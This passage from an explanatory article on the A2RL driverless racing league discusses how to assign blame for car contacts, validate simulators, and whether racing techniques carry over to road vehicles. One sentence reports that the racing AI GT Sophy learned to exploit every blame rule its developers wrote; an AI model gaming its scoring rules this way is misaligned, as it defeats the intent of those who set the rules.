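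**Blame scoring.** The organiser applies one written right-of-way rule to the logs of every contact, and reviewers who don't know which team is which decide the unclear cases. In simulation, the organiser can also rerun the few seconds before the contact with a standard, rule-following driver in one car, then do the same for the other. If the contact disappears only when car A's driver is replaced, that driver probably caused it. The total number of contacts should still affect the score, because GT Sophy learned to exploit every blame rule that its developers wrote.

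The organiser would then publish lap times, the results for each pair and the contact rates side by side. The organiser would still need a few real races to check the simulator, especially how it models sensors and tyres. If simulated cars complete 90% of their passes and real ones 50%, the simulated rankings deserve little trust.

### From the track to the road

A2RL's organisers say racing will make ordinary driverless cars better. Before Imola, Alessandro Tucci told Wilde that what the teams learn will "very soon" reach autonomous systems on city roads, where cars have to cope with pedestrians, cyclists and bad drivers.

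*High-Speed Driverless Racing* (Gan and Labi, 2026), a Purdue University study, reviews research on each part of a driverless car, from sensing to control. Gan and Labi conclude that racing lets engineers test rare and extreme situations that would be too dangerous on public roads. They expect the lessons to apply mainly to fast roads such as freeways, and they caution that differences between tracks and roads, and between racing cars and ordinary vehicles, limit how much carries over. The study does not compare the crash records of cars with and without technology from racing. Both researchers have taken part in driverless racing, and the US Department of Transportation funded the study, though the views are the researchers' own.

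The case for transfer to road cars is strongest for particular components. A car that can detect a stopped vehicle from far away, estimate grip on a dusty surface or keep track of its position when satellite signals fail would also be safer on a freeway. Testing methods may also transfer. Lambertini and colleagues found that safety reports from Waymo and Uber mainly described normal driving and did not mention injecting faults in simulation. The companies may inject faults without publishing it, but a racing team's method could be useful to a road developer that does not.

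The case is weaker for decisions about other people. The cars at Imola never met a pedestrian or a cyclist, and all drove in the same direction. Tucci values the contrast between TUM's consistency and what he calls Unimore's instinct, and expects such differences to carry over to real life. An unusual style can surprise a rival and win a place in a race, but drivers on a road are safer when they can predict what other cars will do, and overtaking there is rarely worth any risk of contact.

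Racing also involves too little driving to establish a low crash rate. At 50 km/h, the American rate of police-reported crashes given earlier equals one crash every 16,600 hours. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does at least as well, a developer would need about 50,000 hours without a crash, ten times the simulated hours that A2RL reported for 2025. Engineers could test the organisers' claim more practically by putting one racing technique, such as a grip map, into an ordinary car and comparing the car's emergency stops and swerves on a closed track with and without the technique.
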